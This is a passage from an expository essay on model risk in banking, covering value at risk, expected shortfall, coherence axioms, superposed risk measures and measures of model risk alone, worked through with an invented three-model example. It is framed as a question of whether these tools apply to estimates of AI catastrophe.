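# Model risk in estimates of AI catastrophe: can finance's superposed risk measures be applied?

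## Risk models, risk measures and the risk that the model is wrong

An AI catastrophe estimate is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause vast harm, such as the deaths of most people alive, within a stated period. Forecasters reach it by argument, expert judgement or a chain of conditional probabilities, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. The reasoning behind that figure could be wrong: it could omit a step or rely on a poor comparison with earlier technologies. A reader who has only the number cannot tell whether the forecaster allowed for such errors by averaging over several lines of reasoning, or simply reported the result of one.

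Banks have faced a version of this problem for decades. A bank holds capital in case prices move against it, and it works out how much it needs from a probability distribution for those moves. Each different distribution counts here as a separate model. If the model is wrong, the amount of capital is probably wrong too, and mathematicians and bank supervisors have tried to measure this risk as well as the risk from price moves. Superposed risk measures, one family of tools for doing this, apply a risk measure to the results that several models give. They all build on the ordinary measures of risk under a single model.

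### Value at risk and expected shortfall

A loss distribution lists what a position could lose over some period and how probable each loss is. Here is an invented example for a portfolio over one day.

| Loss ($ million) | Probability | Chance of losing more than this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 6% | 4% |
| 20 | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% |

The average loss is $2.2 million, which is little help to anyone who has to decide how much capital would see the bank through a bad day. A risk measure is a rule that turns the whole distribution into one number, and in finance people read that number as the capital needed to make the position acceptable. The best-known rule is value at risk (VaR), the loss that the position exceeds with no more than a stated small probability α. Writing L for the loss:

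VaR_α(L) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L > ℓ) ≤ α

At α = 5%, VaR is $10 million, because the chance of losing more than that is 4%, while the chance of losing more than nothing is 10%, which is above α. At α = 1%, VaR is $20 million. Banks often call these the 95% and 99% VaR. JP Morgan introduced the measure in 1994 to put one figure on the risk of the whole firm (Mitra, 2009, *Risk Measures in Quantitative Finance*). A year later the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, based a capital requirement on it.

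VaR is better read as the point at which the bad days begin than as the most a bank can expect to lose, which is how people sometimes describe it. The size of the losses beyond that point does not affect VaR. If the last row of the table changed from $100 million to $1,000 million, VaR at 5% would still be $10 million.

Expected shortfall (ES) does depend on the far end of the table. It is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. The worst 5% of days contains the 1% that lose $100 million, the 3% that lose $20 million and a further 1% drawn from the days that lose $10 million, so

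ES at 5% = (1 × 100 + 3 × 20 + 1 × 10) / 5 = $34 million.

With $1,000 million in the last row it would be $214 million. The general formula, which Müller and Righi, in *Model risk measures*, give for gains rather than losses, averages VaR over every level from 0 up to α:

ES_α(L) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_s(L) ds

This measure is sometimes confused with a similar one, conditional value at risk, which Mitra defines as the average loss on days when the loss exceeds VaR. In the table only 4% of days do so, and their average loss is $40 million, not $34 million. The two definitions agree when the distribution is smooth but differ when individual losses have their own probabilities, as they always do in a table of a few outcomes.

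### The four axioms of coherence

A bank could invent any number of rules for turning a distribution into a figure. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible rule should have, and called a rule with all four coherent. In terms of losses, with ρ for the risk measure, they are:

- **Monotonicity.** If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every outcome, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂). A position that never does worse than another should not need more capital.
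- **Cash invariance.** ρ(L − c) = ρ(L) − c for any fixed sum c. Adding $5 million in cash to a position cuts the capital it needs by $5 million. This is what makes the figure an amount of money: put c = ρ(L) and the remaining requirement is zero.
- **Positive homogeneity.** ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for any λ > 0. Twice the position needs twice the capital, and nothing changes if the bank keeps its books in cents.
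- **Subadditivity.** ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂). Two positions held together should need no more capital than the two held apart, since one may do well when the other does badly. Without this property a bank could lower its requirement by splitting itself in two.

Positive homogeneity, the requirement that risk grow in proportion to the size of a position, is the axiom that practitioners have most reason to doubt. A very large holding is hard to sell quickly, so a position ten times as large can carry more than ten times the risk. *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments* (Cont, 2004) describes a wider class, the convex risk measures of Föllmer and Schied, which drops this requirement but keeps the idea that mixing positions does not add risk.

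VaR satisfies the first three axioms but can violate subadditivity. For example, suppose two loans default independently, each with probability 4%, and each default costs the bank $100 million. The chance of a loss on one loan is below 5%, so its VaR at 5% is zero. The chance of at least one default across both loans is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above 5%, and the chance of two defaults is only 0.16%. VaR for the pair is therefore $100 million, although the VaRs of the separate loans sum to zero. A bank that wanted only to keep VaR low would lend $200 million to one of these borrowers, at a VaR of zero, rather than $100 million to each. ES gives the more reasonable answer, since it is $80 million for each loan alone and $103.2 million for the pair, well under the $160 million sum.

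Coherence also has a consequence that bears directly on wrong models. For bounded losses, as Cont explains, any coherent risk measure equals the highest expected loss over some family of models:

ρ(L) = sup E_P[L], taken over the models P in the family

For ES at 5%, for example, the family contains every distribution in which no probability is more than 20 times (1/0.05) its value in the original table. The worst of these distributions puts 20% on the $100 million loss, 60% on $20 million and the remaining 20% on $10 million. Its average loss is 20 + 12 + 2 = $34 million, the same figure as above.

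A bank that uses ES has allowed for a wrong model only in a limited sense. Every model in that family reweights the same table, by a factor of at most twenty. A loss missing from the table therefore has probability zero in all of them. The choice of α determines the family, whether or not its members are plausible alternatives. Cont similarly objects that the concept of a coherent risk measure does not separate market risk from uncertainty about the model.

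### What counts as model risk

Model risk is the risk of loss or bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. This definition combines several that differ slightly.

Emanuel Derman, who worked on pricing models at Goldman Sachs, drew up an early list of types of model risk in *Model Risk* (1996). Kato and Yoshiba (2000), in *Model Risk and Its Control*, reproduce his seven types: a subject to which modelling does not apply; an incorrect model; a correct model with an incorrect solution; a correct model put to an inappropriate use; a badly approximated solution; bugs in software or hardware; and unstable data. Most of these can be fixed, at least in principle, by finding the bug, redoing the algebra or building a better model. The first cannot be fixed this way, because if a subject does not lend itself to modelling, there is no better distribution to switch to.

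Bank supervisors defined model risk by its consequences. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance to American banks known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on "incorrect or misused model outputs and reports". It attributes this risk mainly to fundamental errors in the model and to incorrect use or a misunderstanding of the model's limits. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. It refers more narrowly to adverse financial consequences but still includes misuse, noting that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high model risk if a bank misapplies it.

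Both documents use the word "model" for a method of producing estimates, a looser sense than a single probability distribution. The 2011 text covered methods whose inputs were wholly expert judgement, provided that a number came out at the end. Had a bank relied on a forecaster's 1%, the method behind it could have fallen under that definition. The 2026 text confines the term to complex quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic of the sort people do in spreadsheets, so a forecaster who multiplied four guessed probabilities together would probably fall outside it. (It also sets generative and agentic AI aside, but that exclusion concerns AI tools that banks use, which is a separate matter from the danger AI might pose.)

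Several other things can make a risk figure disappoint, and it helps to keep them apart.

The table of losses describes market risk. If the portfolio loses $100 million in a day, and the model had given that loss a 1% chance, the model may have been right and the bank unlucky, or the true chance may have been 3%. Model risk is the possibility that the model's probabilities are wrong, and one day's loss isn't enough to tell whether they were.

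**Parameter uncertainty** means not knowing the right numbers within a model. If the probability of the $100 million loss rises from 1% to 2%, with the extra point taken from the days with no loss, ES at 5% rises from $34 million to $52 million, while VaR at 5% stays at $10 million. In a trading year of about 250 days, the bank should see such a loss two or three times if the probability is 1% and five times if it is 2%, so a year with four of them would not show which figure is right.

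**Structural uncertainty** means not knowing whether the model has the right form. Kato and Yoshiba priced a five-year option to buy dollars for yen with two models: the standard Black-Scholes model, which holds interest rates fixed, and a model by Amin and Jarrow, which lets interest rates in both countries vary along with the exchange rate. The prices were almost the same, 5.49 and 5.48 yen per dollar, when the correlation between the exchange rate and dollar interest rates was 0.05, the value in their historical data. When they moved that correlation towards 1, the Amin-Jarrow price fell by more than 20%, while the Black-Scholes price did not change because that model doesn't include the correlation. A bank using Amin-Jarrow would face parameter uncertainty about the correlation and could at least test different values, but a bank using only Black-Scholes could not, and might well have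 been reassured by how closely the two prices agreed at 0.05.

**Coding error** is a mismatch between the model and the program meant to compute it. Derman counts it as model risk, whereas Kato and Yoshiba exclude software bugs and errors in the input of market prices. Risk Magazine's *The Principles & Practice of Verifying Derivative Prices* (2001) treats errors in large pricing systems as inevitable and traces many mispricings to careless entry of a contract's terms, such as holidays and date conventions.

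**Misuse** can happen even when the mathematics and code are correct. The same Risk Magazine article describes a model for a product that depends on both share prices and currencies. Ignoring exchange-rate volatility may be a fair simplification in calm markets, but it becomes a bad one if a trader keeps using the model during a currency crisis.

A bank can learn something about parameter and structural uncertainty by computing its risk figure under many models and looking at the spread. But the spread will not reveal a bug that all the runs share, or a manager who reads the figure as a guarantee, so any method that compares models captures only part of what supervisors mean by model risk.

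### Losses from wrong models

In March 1997, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced that its New York derivatives unit had lost $83 million. Cont attributes the loss to an internal pricing model that overvalued a portfolio of swaps and options on US interest rates. This is a fairly clear case of model risk, because the error was in the valuation itself. *Model Error*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, gives the same figure for this loss. The two sources disagree about the size of another loss that spring, on interest-rate options that NatWest's investment bank had mispriced. Cont puts it at £50 million and the Boston article at £90 million.

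Kato and Yoshiba describe another case that shows how such losses can grow. An unnamed bank priced caps on German interest rates (contracts that pay out when rates rise above a set level) using the volatility of the nearest contract quoted on brokers' screens. This method mispriced contracts far from those quotes. Some dealers noticed, traded heavily in the mispriced contracts, and booked profits that existed only in the bank's own valuation. When the bank corrected the model, it reported losses of tens of billions of yen. Kato and Yoshiba worked from press reports and warn that their account may include conjecture, but the mechanism is believable. If traders are paid to find contracts that the model misprices in their favour, its errors do not stay scattered at random across the portfolio.

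The more famous disasters are harder to attribute to a model. Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund, had bet that the gaps between the yields on riskier and safer debt would narrow. They widened suddenly after the Russian crisis of 1998, and the fund suffered huge losses. Kato and Yoshiba report two kinds of explanation. One is that the fund could not get out of its positions once buyers disappeared, which its model reportedly did not allow for. The other is that it had wrong assumptions and poor data about the distribution of prices. Both are failures of modelling in some sense, but with less debt the fund might have survived either. *Finance Isn't Science* (Heires, 2012) attributes JPMorgan's multi-billion-dollar trading losses of 2012 only partly to over-reliance on a VaR model.

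All these firms eventually learned from a market price or a rival's valuation that their figure was wrong, and the wider financial system could bear the cost.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Mitra's examples are the chance of throwing a six and the chance of rain. A die can also illustrate the difference between randomness and ignorance. Even someone who knows that a die is fair cannot predict the next throw, because the result is random. Not knowing whether the die is loaded is ignorance, which a few hundred throws would remove. The table of losses describes randomness, while doubt about whether it is the right table is ignorance. An AI catastrophe either happens or does not, and nobody can rerun the century to count how often it does, so an estimate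 of 1% mostly reflects the forecaster's ignorance of the true odds.

People disagree about whether the distinction should change any calculation. The classical view of decision-making, which Cont associates with Leonard Savage, is that it should not. A bank would weight each model by its credibility, average the models into a single distribution, and treat the result like any other risk. Cont objects that risk managers average over outcomes within a model but tend to look at the worst case across models, for instance by testing a portfolio against extreme scenarios. Few of them could say how much weight one model of volatility deserves against another.

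## Superposed risk measures: a risk measure applied across models

Cont describes risk managers who use one rule for randomness within a model and another for uncertainty about which model is right. In *Measuring model risk in financial risk management and pricing*, Jokhadze and Schmidt (2020) generalize this practice into superposed risk measures. They compute an ordinary risk measure under every model in a set, then apply a risk measure to the results as if they were the possible losses on a single position.

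Qian, Wang and Wen (2015), in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, had already described the same two layers under another name, for choosing portfolios. Jokhadze and Schmidt applied this approach to market risk and also proposed measures of model risk alone. Jokhadze's doctoral thesis (2025), *ფინანსური მოდელების რისკების შეფასება* ("Assessing the risks of financial models"), gives a fuller account in Georgian.

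### Building the definition

A superposed risk measure starts with a set of models, M. The set can be a short list or infinite, such as all normal distributions with mean zero. Here is an invented set of three models for the one-day return on a $1,000 million portfolio. The base model is the table of losses used earlier to illustrate VaR and ES.

| Return | Loss ($ million) | Calm model | Base model | Crisis model |
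|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 96% | 90% | 80% |
| −1% | 10 | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| −2% | 20 | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| −10% | 100 | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The bank next applies the inner measure, which gives one figure ρ_m for each model m. If the inner measure is ES over the worst 5% of days, the figures are $10 million under the calm model, $34 million under the base model and (4 × 100 + 1 × 20) / 5 = $84 million under the crisis model. If it is VaR at 5%, they are $0, $10 million and $20 million. Either measure gives a function, which Jokhadze writes as a bold ρ(X), that assigns a capital requirement to each model.

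The outer measure ζ turns that function into a single number:

ζ∘ρ(X) = ζ(−ρ(X))

The minus sign is bookkeeping. X stands for what the position gains, and both measures take gains as their input and return a capital requirement. The inner results 10, 34 and 84 are requirements, so a high number is bad, and applying ζ to them unchanged would count 84 as a large gain. The minus sign turns them into a position that loses $84 million if the crisis model is right, $34 million if the base model is right and $10 million if the calm one is. For anyone who works with losses L = −X throughout, the signs cancel, and the rule is to apply ζ to the inner figures as though they were losses:

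S(L) = ζ(ρ(L))

### The special cases

The simplest outer measure returns the figure from one chosen model. If a bank has settled on the base model, that figure is its ordinary ES of $34 million. Every risk measure in everyday use is therefore a superposed measure of this kind.

The worst-case measure uses no weights and takes the highest figure in the set, sup ρ_m(L) over all m in M, which is $84 million here.

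The other versions need model weights μ. Banks can estimate these from data, but suppose for now that the calm model has a weight of 50%, the base model 40% and the crisis model 10%. The model-weighted measure is the average of the inner figures:

∫ ρ_m(L) dμ(m) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 34 + 0.1 × 84 = $27 million

This is neutral towards model risk, since it treats a spread of possible requirements the same as their average. Jokhadze doubts that many risk managers want that. A manager who worries about the tail of the market will probably worry about the tail of the models too, while a hedge fund manager might accept a lot of model risk if the expected profit were high enough.

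Superposed VaR and superposed ES allow for such preferences. Jokhadze states their levels as confidence levels, so in the next two formulas α = 80% refers to the worst 20% of the model weight:

VaR_α,ρ,μ(X) = the smallest x for which μ({m : ρ_m(X) > x}) ≤ 1 − α

ES_α,ρ,μ(X) = 1/(1 − α) ∫_α^1 VaR_γ,ρ,μ(X) dγ

With ES as the inner measure, superposed VaR at 80% is $34 million. Only the crisis model gives a higher figure, and its weight of 10% is within the permitted 20%. Superposed ES averages over the worst 20%, which consists of the crisis model's 10% and 10% from the base model, so it is (10 × 84 + 10 × 34) / 20 = $59 million.

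*Enhancing Tail Risk Measurement* (Jokhadze and Purtukhia, 2024) has 0 as the lower limit of the integral, where the thesis has α. The 0 must be a mistake, because it would give the plain weighted average divided by 1 − α. In the example this is $135 million, more than the portfolio can lose in a day under any of the three models.

ES applied to ES is the version Jokhadze recommends for setting capital, mainly because it has two separate confidence levels. The inner one expresses how much market risk the bank will bear, and the outer one how much model risk. If the inner level stays at the worst 5% of days, the outer level moves the result all the way from the weighted average to the worst case:

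| Share of model weight in the outer ES | Nested ES ($ million) |
|---|---|
| all of it | 27 |
| worst 50% | 44 |
| worst 20% | 59 |
| worst 10% or less | 84 |

The bank could also keep the plain average across models and make the inner measure stricter. ES over the worst 1% of days is $20 million under the calm model and $100 million under each of the others, which averages to $60 million. That is almost the same capital as the $59 million above, so a supervisor could not tell from the total alone whether the bank was being careful about markets or about its models.

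The next table shows the results for both inner measures. In its last row, the risk measure is applied only once, to the mixture distribution, so the result is not a superposed measure.

| Rule across models | Inner VaR, 5% ($ million) | Inner ES, 5% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 20 | 84 |
| Model-weighted | 6 | 27 |
| Superposed VaR, worst 20% | 10 | 34 |
| Superposed ES, worst 20% | 15 | 59 |
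| Mixture distribution | 10 | 29 |

### Why coherence carries over

Jokhadze and Schmidt proved that a superposed risk measure is coherent if the outer measure ζ and every inner measure ρ_m are coherent. The same holds with "convex" in place of "coherent". A bank that combines risk measures this way therefore knows that the result still behaves sensibly. In terms of losses, the proof runs as follows.

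- **Monotonicity.** If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every outcome, then ρ_m(L₁) ≤ ρ_m(L₂) for every model m. The whole function ρ(L₁) therefore lies at or below ρ(L₂), and since ζ is monotone, S(L₁) ≤ S(L₂).
- **Cash invariance.** Adding cash c lowers every inner figure by c. The function shifts down by c everywhere, so ζ also falls by c.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying the position by λ > 0 multiplies every inner figure by λ, and hence the outer figure too.
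- **Subadditivity.** For every model, ρ_m(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ_m(L₁) + ρ_m(L₂). Because ζ is monotone, S(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ζ(ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂)). Because ζ is subadditive, the right-hand side is at most S(L₁) + S(L₂).

Convexity follows from the convexity of each layer if a blend λL₁ + (1 − λ)L₂ replaces the two positions in the last step. Qian and colleagues gave this argument in 2015. They wanted it because it makes finding the best decision a convex optimisation problem, provided that losses are also convex in the decision and the permitted decisions form a convex set. A search in such a problem cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

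Both the inner and outer measures have to satisfy the condition. Superposed VaR can fail to be subadditive even when the inner measure is ES, as ordinary VaR did for the two loans. Suppose one position loses $100 million only if model A is right, another loses $100 million only if model B is right, and each model has a weight of 4%. An outer VaR at 5% requires no capital for either position alone but $100 million for the pair, so a bank can need more capital if it spreads its exposure across different modelling assumptions.

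### The robust representation

The representation of a coherent measure as a highest expected loss has a looser version for convex measures, which Cuchiero, Gazzani and Klein (2022), in *Risk measures under model uncertainty*, set out for positions with bounded outcomes:

ρ(L) = sup over Q of { E_Q[L] − a(Q) }

Here Q can be any distribution, but the measure subtracts a penalty a(Q) from its expected loss. A distribution with a high penalty affects the result only if its expected loss is very large. For a coherent measure, the penalty is zero for distributions in the family and infinite for all others.

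Jokhadze's thesis proves that a superposed measure has a representation of the same kind, provided that both layers are convex and satisfy certain continuity conditions. Write a_m for the penalty of the inner measure under model m, and b for the penalty of the outer measure, which applies to model weights. Then

S(L) = sup over Q of { E_Q[L] − γ(Q) }

γ(Q) = inf { ∫ a_m(Q_m) ν(dm) + b(ν) }, over all weights ν and distributions Q_m that blend to Q

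The penalty γ(Q) is the smallest total penalty for changing the bank's beliefs so that they yield Q. Replacing the model weights μ with other weights ν carries a penalty of b(ν), and replacing the distribution inside each model m with another distribution Q_m carries a penalty of a_m(Q_m). The total is b(ν) plus the average of the penalties a_m(Q_m) under the new weights ν, and Q is the mixture of the distributions Q_m under the same weights.

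To prove this, Jokhadze substitutes the inner representation into the outer one, which gives an average over models with a separate supremum for each model. A lemma shows that the value is the same if one instead chooses a distribution for each model, averages over the models, and then takes a single supremum over all such choices. Grouping the choices that average to the same Q gives the penalty γ. Righi (2018), in *A theory for combinations of risk measures*, had found a similar penalty for arbitrary mixtures of convex risk measures.

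The nested ES of $59 million is the highest expected loss under any permitted reweighting of the models and of the outcomes within them. Both layers are coherent, so a reweighting is either permitted without penalty or ruled out. An outer ES over the worst 20% allows any model's weight to rise to as much as five times its original value, and the inner ES allows an outcome's probability within a model to rise to as much as twenty times its original value. The reweighting that produces the $59 million raises the crisis model from 10% to 50%, puts the other 50% on the base model and drops the calm one. Within the base model it puts 20% on the $100 million loss, 60% on $20 million and 20% on $10 million. Within the crisis model it puts 80% on $100 million and 20% on $20 million. Across the two models, the $100 million loss has a probability of 50%, the $20 million loss 40% and the $10 million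 loss 10%, so the expected loss is 50 + 8 + 1 = $59 million.

The two layers together raise the probability of the $100 million loss more than sixtyfold, from an average of 0.8% under the original weights. A loss missing from all three models would still have a probability of zero.

### Superposing is different from mixing

The classical approach measures risk only after averaging the models. In the example, the resulting mixture distribution gives a 92% chance of no loss, a 4.9% chance of losing $10 million, a 2.3% chance of losing $20 million and a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million. Its VaR at 5% is $10 million, and its ES is (0.8 × 100 + 2.3 × 20 + 1.9 × 10) / 5 = $29 million.

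Jokhadze has two objections to applying VaR to the mixture. One is that the result differs from the model-weighted VaR and so lacks an intuitive meaning. But the model-weighted VaR seems to be the one that lacks such a meaning. If the weights are right, the chance of losing more than the mixture's VaR of $10 million is 3.1%, which is within the 5% limit, while the chance of losing more than the model-weighted VaR of $6 million is 8%.

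The other complaint, that VaR on the mixture takes no account of how much VaR varies from model to model, is sound. A second bank could have three identical models, each equal to the mixture above. Averaging the models would give both banks the same table, and so the same mixture figures of $10 million and $29 million. But the second bank's nested ES would also be $29 million, because its models are identical, while the first bank's is $59 million.

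The difference matters when a bank relies on the same model day after day. Over 250 trading days the mixture implies an average of two losses of $100 million, which is what the second bank should expect under every model. The first bank should expect none if the calm model is right, two or three under the base model and ten under the crisis model. A Bayesian could correctly reply that the bank should mix the models' forecasts for the whole year, which would preserve this pattern. The bank would lose it by mixing the forecasts one day at a time and treating the days as independent.

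Unlike with VaR, the model-weighted average of ES can never exceed the ES of the mixture. The weighted average uses the worst 5% of days from each model separately, while the mixture's ES uses the worst 5% overall, which can include more days from the crisis model. That is why the example gives $29 million for the mixture and only $27 million for the weighted average.

For the same reason, the worst case across models can be lower than the risk under a mixture of them. Suppose one model has a certain loss of $20 million, and another has a 1% chance of losing $100 million and otherwise no loss. ES at 5% is $20 million under each, so the worst case is also $20 million. In an equal mixture, the worst 5% consists of 0.5% at $100 million and 4.5% at $20 million, so ES is $28 million. A bank that held the worst-case amount would have $8 million less capital than one that held the mixture's ES.

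Mixing and superposing do sometimes agree. Qian and colleagues show that if both layers are plain averages, the result is the expected loss under the mixture. A less obvious case involves the entropic risk measure, (1/λ) log E[e^{λL}], which gives more importance to large losses as λ rises. Use it for the inner layer with parameter λ and for the outer layer with parameter δ, and the superposed measure is

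S(L) = (1/δ) log ∫ (E_m[e^{λL}])^{δ/λ} dμ(m)

When δ = λ the exponent is 1, and the formula becomes the entropic measure of the mixture. So in this family, mixing the models means being exactly as averse to model risk as to market risk. When δ is larger than λ, the superposed figure is at least as high as the mixture's. The penalty γ is here the sum of two relative entropies (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). The first, for the distortions within models, is divided by λ, and the second, for the distortion of the weights, is divided by δ. The thesis prints a minus sign before the second term, but its general formula for γ adds the two.

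Cuchiero and colleagues find conditions under which the worst case reduces to a mixture for risk measures that depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on how probable they are. The largest possible loss is one such measure. It is $20 million under the calm model and $100 million under the other two, so the worst case is $100 million, which is also the largest possible loss under the mixture. Their result does not cover VaR and ES, which depend on probabilities.

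### The worst case: objections and a defence

Jokhadze and Purtukhia dismiss the worst-case measure as impractical. They argue that it greatly overstates market risk, that hedging or insuring against the worst case is usually very expensive, and that neither risk managers nor regulators ask for such protection. In the example, the crisis model alone determines the $84 million, and it would do so even if its weight were one in a million.

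New data do not change the worst-case figure unless someone removes a model from the set, but they do change the weighted versions. In *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Ma, Chen and Xu (2024) apply two layers of risk measure to a series of decisions and update the weights after each observation. If the true model is in the set, the weights concentrate on it as data accumulate, and the superposed figure approaches the one that the true model alone would give. If the base model in the example were true, nested ES would eventually settle at $34 million, while the worst case would stay at $84 million.

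How much the worst case overstates capital depends on the most extreme model in the set. In an example from Jokhadze's thesis, an asset is worth €1 and its logarithmic return over a year is normal with mean zero. The standard deviation is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, following a beta distribution with an average of 0.714. At that average, the 95% VaR is 69 cents. Applying the thesis's formula across the whole range, with 95% for both layers, gives a superposed VaR of about 79 cents. The worst case is about 81 cents, only about 2 cents more.

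At the other extreme, Jokhadze and Purtukhia study the German DAX 30 share index with a model set that contains every generalised Pareto distribution, a family statisticians use for extreme losses. The scale of these distributions has no upper limit, so the worst case over the full set is infinite. In the thesis's simulations of the same index, the highest 99% ES was 54% above the average. But a longer simulation might have found a higher one, so a worst case calculated this way depends partly on how long the simulation runs.

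Qian and colleagues used American shares to test how much return a worst-case method gives up. In 1,000 trials with two randomly chosen shares, they compared a composite measure (VaR applied to the expected return) with a worst-case method designed to give the same 95% assurance. The composite measure gave a higher guaranteed return in every trial, by 0.070% on average. They also ran portfolios of four shares over 300 trading days in 2010 and 2011. The portfolios chosen with nested ES and with a worst-case version of VaR both earned an average of 0.087% a day, with the same standard deviation of 1.17%. Those chosen by applying ES to the expected return earned more, 0.096% a day, but with a standard deviation of 1.34%. Qian and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from this test, and it gives little reason to think that the worst-case approach performs worse than nested ES in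 practice.

The main argument for the worst case is that it needs no weights. Every other version treats μ as known, and if μ is wrong, the bank has only moved its model risk from the models to the weights. With a 10% weight on the crisis model, nested ES over the worst 20% is $59 million. If the calm model's weight were adjusted to compensate, lowering the crisis model's weight to 5% would reduce the figure to $46.5 million, and raising it to 20% would increase the figure to $84 million, which is the worst-case figure whatever the weights.

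The worst case still depends on judgement, because somebody has to decide which models belong in the set. Adding one extreme model can double the worst case, but it would barely change a weighted measure if that model had a tiny weight. The choice between the two measures depends on which judgement the bank can better defend. A bank with decades of daily prices may be able to defend a set of weights. If it has almost no data, it may only be able to say which models it cannot rule out, and using the worst case at least avoids assuming that it knows more.

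*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) proposes an intermediate option, a risk measure that uses several models and several sets of weights on them. In the three-model example, suppose the bank will say only that the crisis model's weight is between 5% and 20%, the base model's is 40%, and the calm model's is the remainder. The model-weighted ES then ranges from $23.3 million to $34.4 million. A cautious bank could hold the higher amount, which is still far below $84 million.

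Another possibility is to use weights for parameter uncertainty and the worst case for structural uncertainty. *A Composite Bayesian Risk--Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) does this for distributions with an unknown centre, spread and shape. For each candidate centre and spread, it takes the worst case over a set of possible distributions. It then applies an outer risk measure to these worst-case costs, using data to weight the candidate centres and spreads.

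## Measuring model risk on its own: the axioms

The nested ES of $59 million in the three-model example covers both the chance of a bad day and doubt about which model describes those days correctly. A bank has to measure the two separately if it wants to set a limit for each or know which one accounts for more of its capital requirement. Jokhadze and Schmidt proposed axioms for a measure of model risk alone, and Jokhadze's thesis sets them out with proofs.

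### The two axioms

A measure of this kind takes the figures ρ_m(L) that the models give for one position and returns a single number, MR(L), for how far they differ. The figures can be VaR or ES, but they can also be prices or hedge ratios. Jokhadze asks for two things:

- **Model risk cannot exceed the disagreement.** If every model's figure lies in the interval [a, b], then MR(L) ≤ b − a.
- **Agreement means no model risk.** If ρ_m(L) is the same for every model m in the set, then MR(L) = 0.

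ES is $10 million, $34 million and $84 million under the three models, so the model risk of that portfolio is at most $84 million minus $10 million, or $74 million. The second axiom nearly follows from the first. When all the models give the same figure, the interval has zero length, so the first axiom already limits model risk to at most zero. The second adds only that model risk cannot be negative in that case, although it can be negative in other cases.

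Jokhadze treats positive homogeneity as optional. Together with the first axiom, it ensures that model risk is measured in the same monetary units as the figures.

These requirements are weak because they stop a bank from reporting more model risk than its models' disagreement could justify but set no minimum. A measure equal to half the distance between the highest and lowest figures would satisfy them, and so would one that returned zero for every position.

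### Why three of the coherence axioms do not apply

A coherent risk measure also satisfies monotonicity, cash invariance and subadditivity. Jokhadze requires none of them here, reasoning that model risk describes how much a figure varies across models rather than how large the loss is.

Model risk measured on its own violates monotonicity, which would require a worse position to have at least as much model risk. A contract that is certain to lose $200 million is worse in every outcome than the example portfolio, which never loses more than $100 million. But the contract has zero model risk, because every model gives it the same loss.

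Cash invariance fails for a similar reason. Adding $5 million in cash lowers the three ES figures to $5 million, $29 million and $79 million but leaves the gaps between them unchanged. If model risk had to fall by $5 million too, $5 million of cash alone would have a model risk of minus $5 million, which breaks the second axiom. Adding a constant also leaves the standard deviation unchanged, a property that *A composition between risk and deviation measures* (2015) calls translation insensitivity.

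Subadditivity is the least obvious of the three to reject, since diversification usually helps. Take again the two loans that each have a 4% chance of costing the bank $100 million. Suppose one model treats the defaults as independent, while another has both borrowers default together or not at all. Both models give each loan an ES at 5% of $80 million, so neither loan has any model risk by itself. For the pair, ES is $103.2 million under the first model and $160 million under the second, a difference of $56.8 million. A subadditive measure could not register this difference, because it can't assign the pair more model risk than the sum for the two loans, which is zero. Barrieu and Scandolo (2013), in *Assessing Financial Model Risk*, likewise trace part of a combined position's model risk to its joint distribution.

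### The worst-case range and the benchmark

The simplest measure that satisfies both axioms is the worst-case range, the highest figure minus the lowest:

MR_WC(L) = sup ρ_m(L) − inf ρ_m(L)

In the example, the range is 84 − 10 = $74 million. In Jokhadze's view, it tends to overstate the risk, as the worst-case risk measure does. It is also awkward to use as a capital charge. A bank that held $34 million under its base model and added the whole range would have $108 million, more than the portfolio can lose under any of the three models. The calm model's low figure of $10 million widens the range, but a lower figure is no reason to hold more capital.

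Jokhadze's other measures therefore start from a benchmark ρ⁰, the risk figure in actual use. It could be the VaR from a normal distribution fitted to past prices, or the result of a stress test that is not in the model set at all. The only condition is that it lie between the lowest and highest figures in the set, and if it doesn't, the bank can add a suitable model. The superposed model risk measure is then

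MR(L) = ζ(ρ⁰(L) − ρ(L))

where ζ is an outer measure, as before. With the base model as benchmark, the differences ρ⁰ − ρ_m are +24 for the calm model, 0 for the base model and −50 for the crisis model. They are the bank's surplus or shortfall of capital, in millions of dollars, if each model is right. The outer measure treats the shortfall of 50 as a loss.

Both axioms hold. If all the figures lie in [a, b], so does the benchmark, and no shortfall can exceed b − a. Because ζ is monotone and returns a sure loss unchanged, its value cannot exceed b − a. If all the models give the same figure, the benchmark equals it, so every difference is zero and ζ(0) = 0.

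Three choices of ζ give the measures that Jokhadze uses most. Expected model risk is the average shortfall under the model weights μ. Model VaR and model ES apply the familiar tail measures to the same shortfalls, with α again a confidence level:

EMR(L) = ∫ [ρ_m(L) − ρ⁰(L)] dμ(m)

MVaR_α(L) = the smallest x for which μ({m : ρ_m(L) − ρ⁰(L) > x}) ≤ 1 − α

MES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) ∫_α^1 MVaR_γ(L) dγ

The table below applies them to the example, using the earlier weights of 50%, 40% and 10% and three possible benchmarks. All figures are in millions of dollars.

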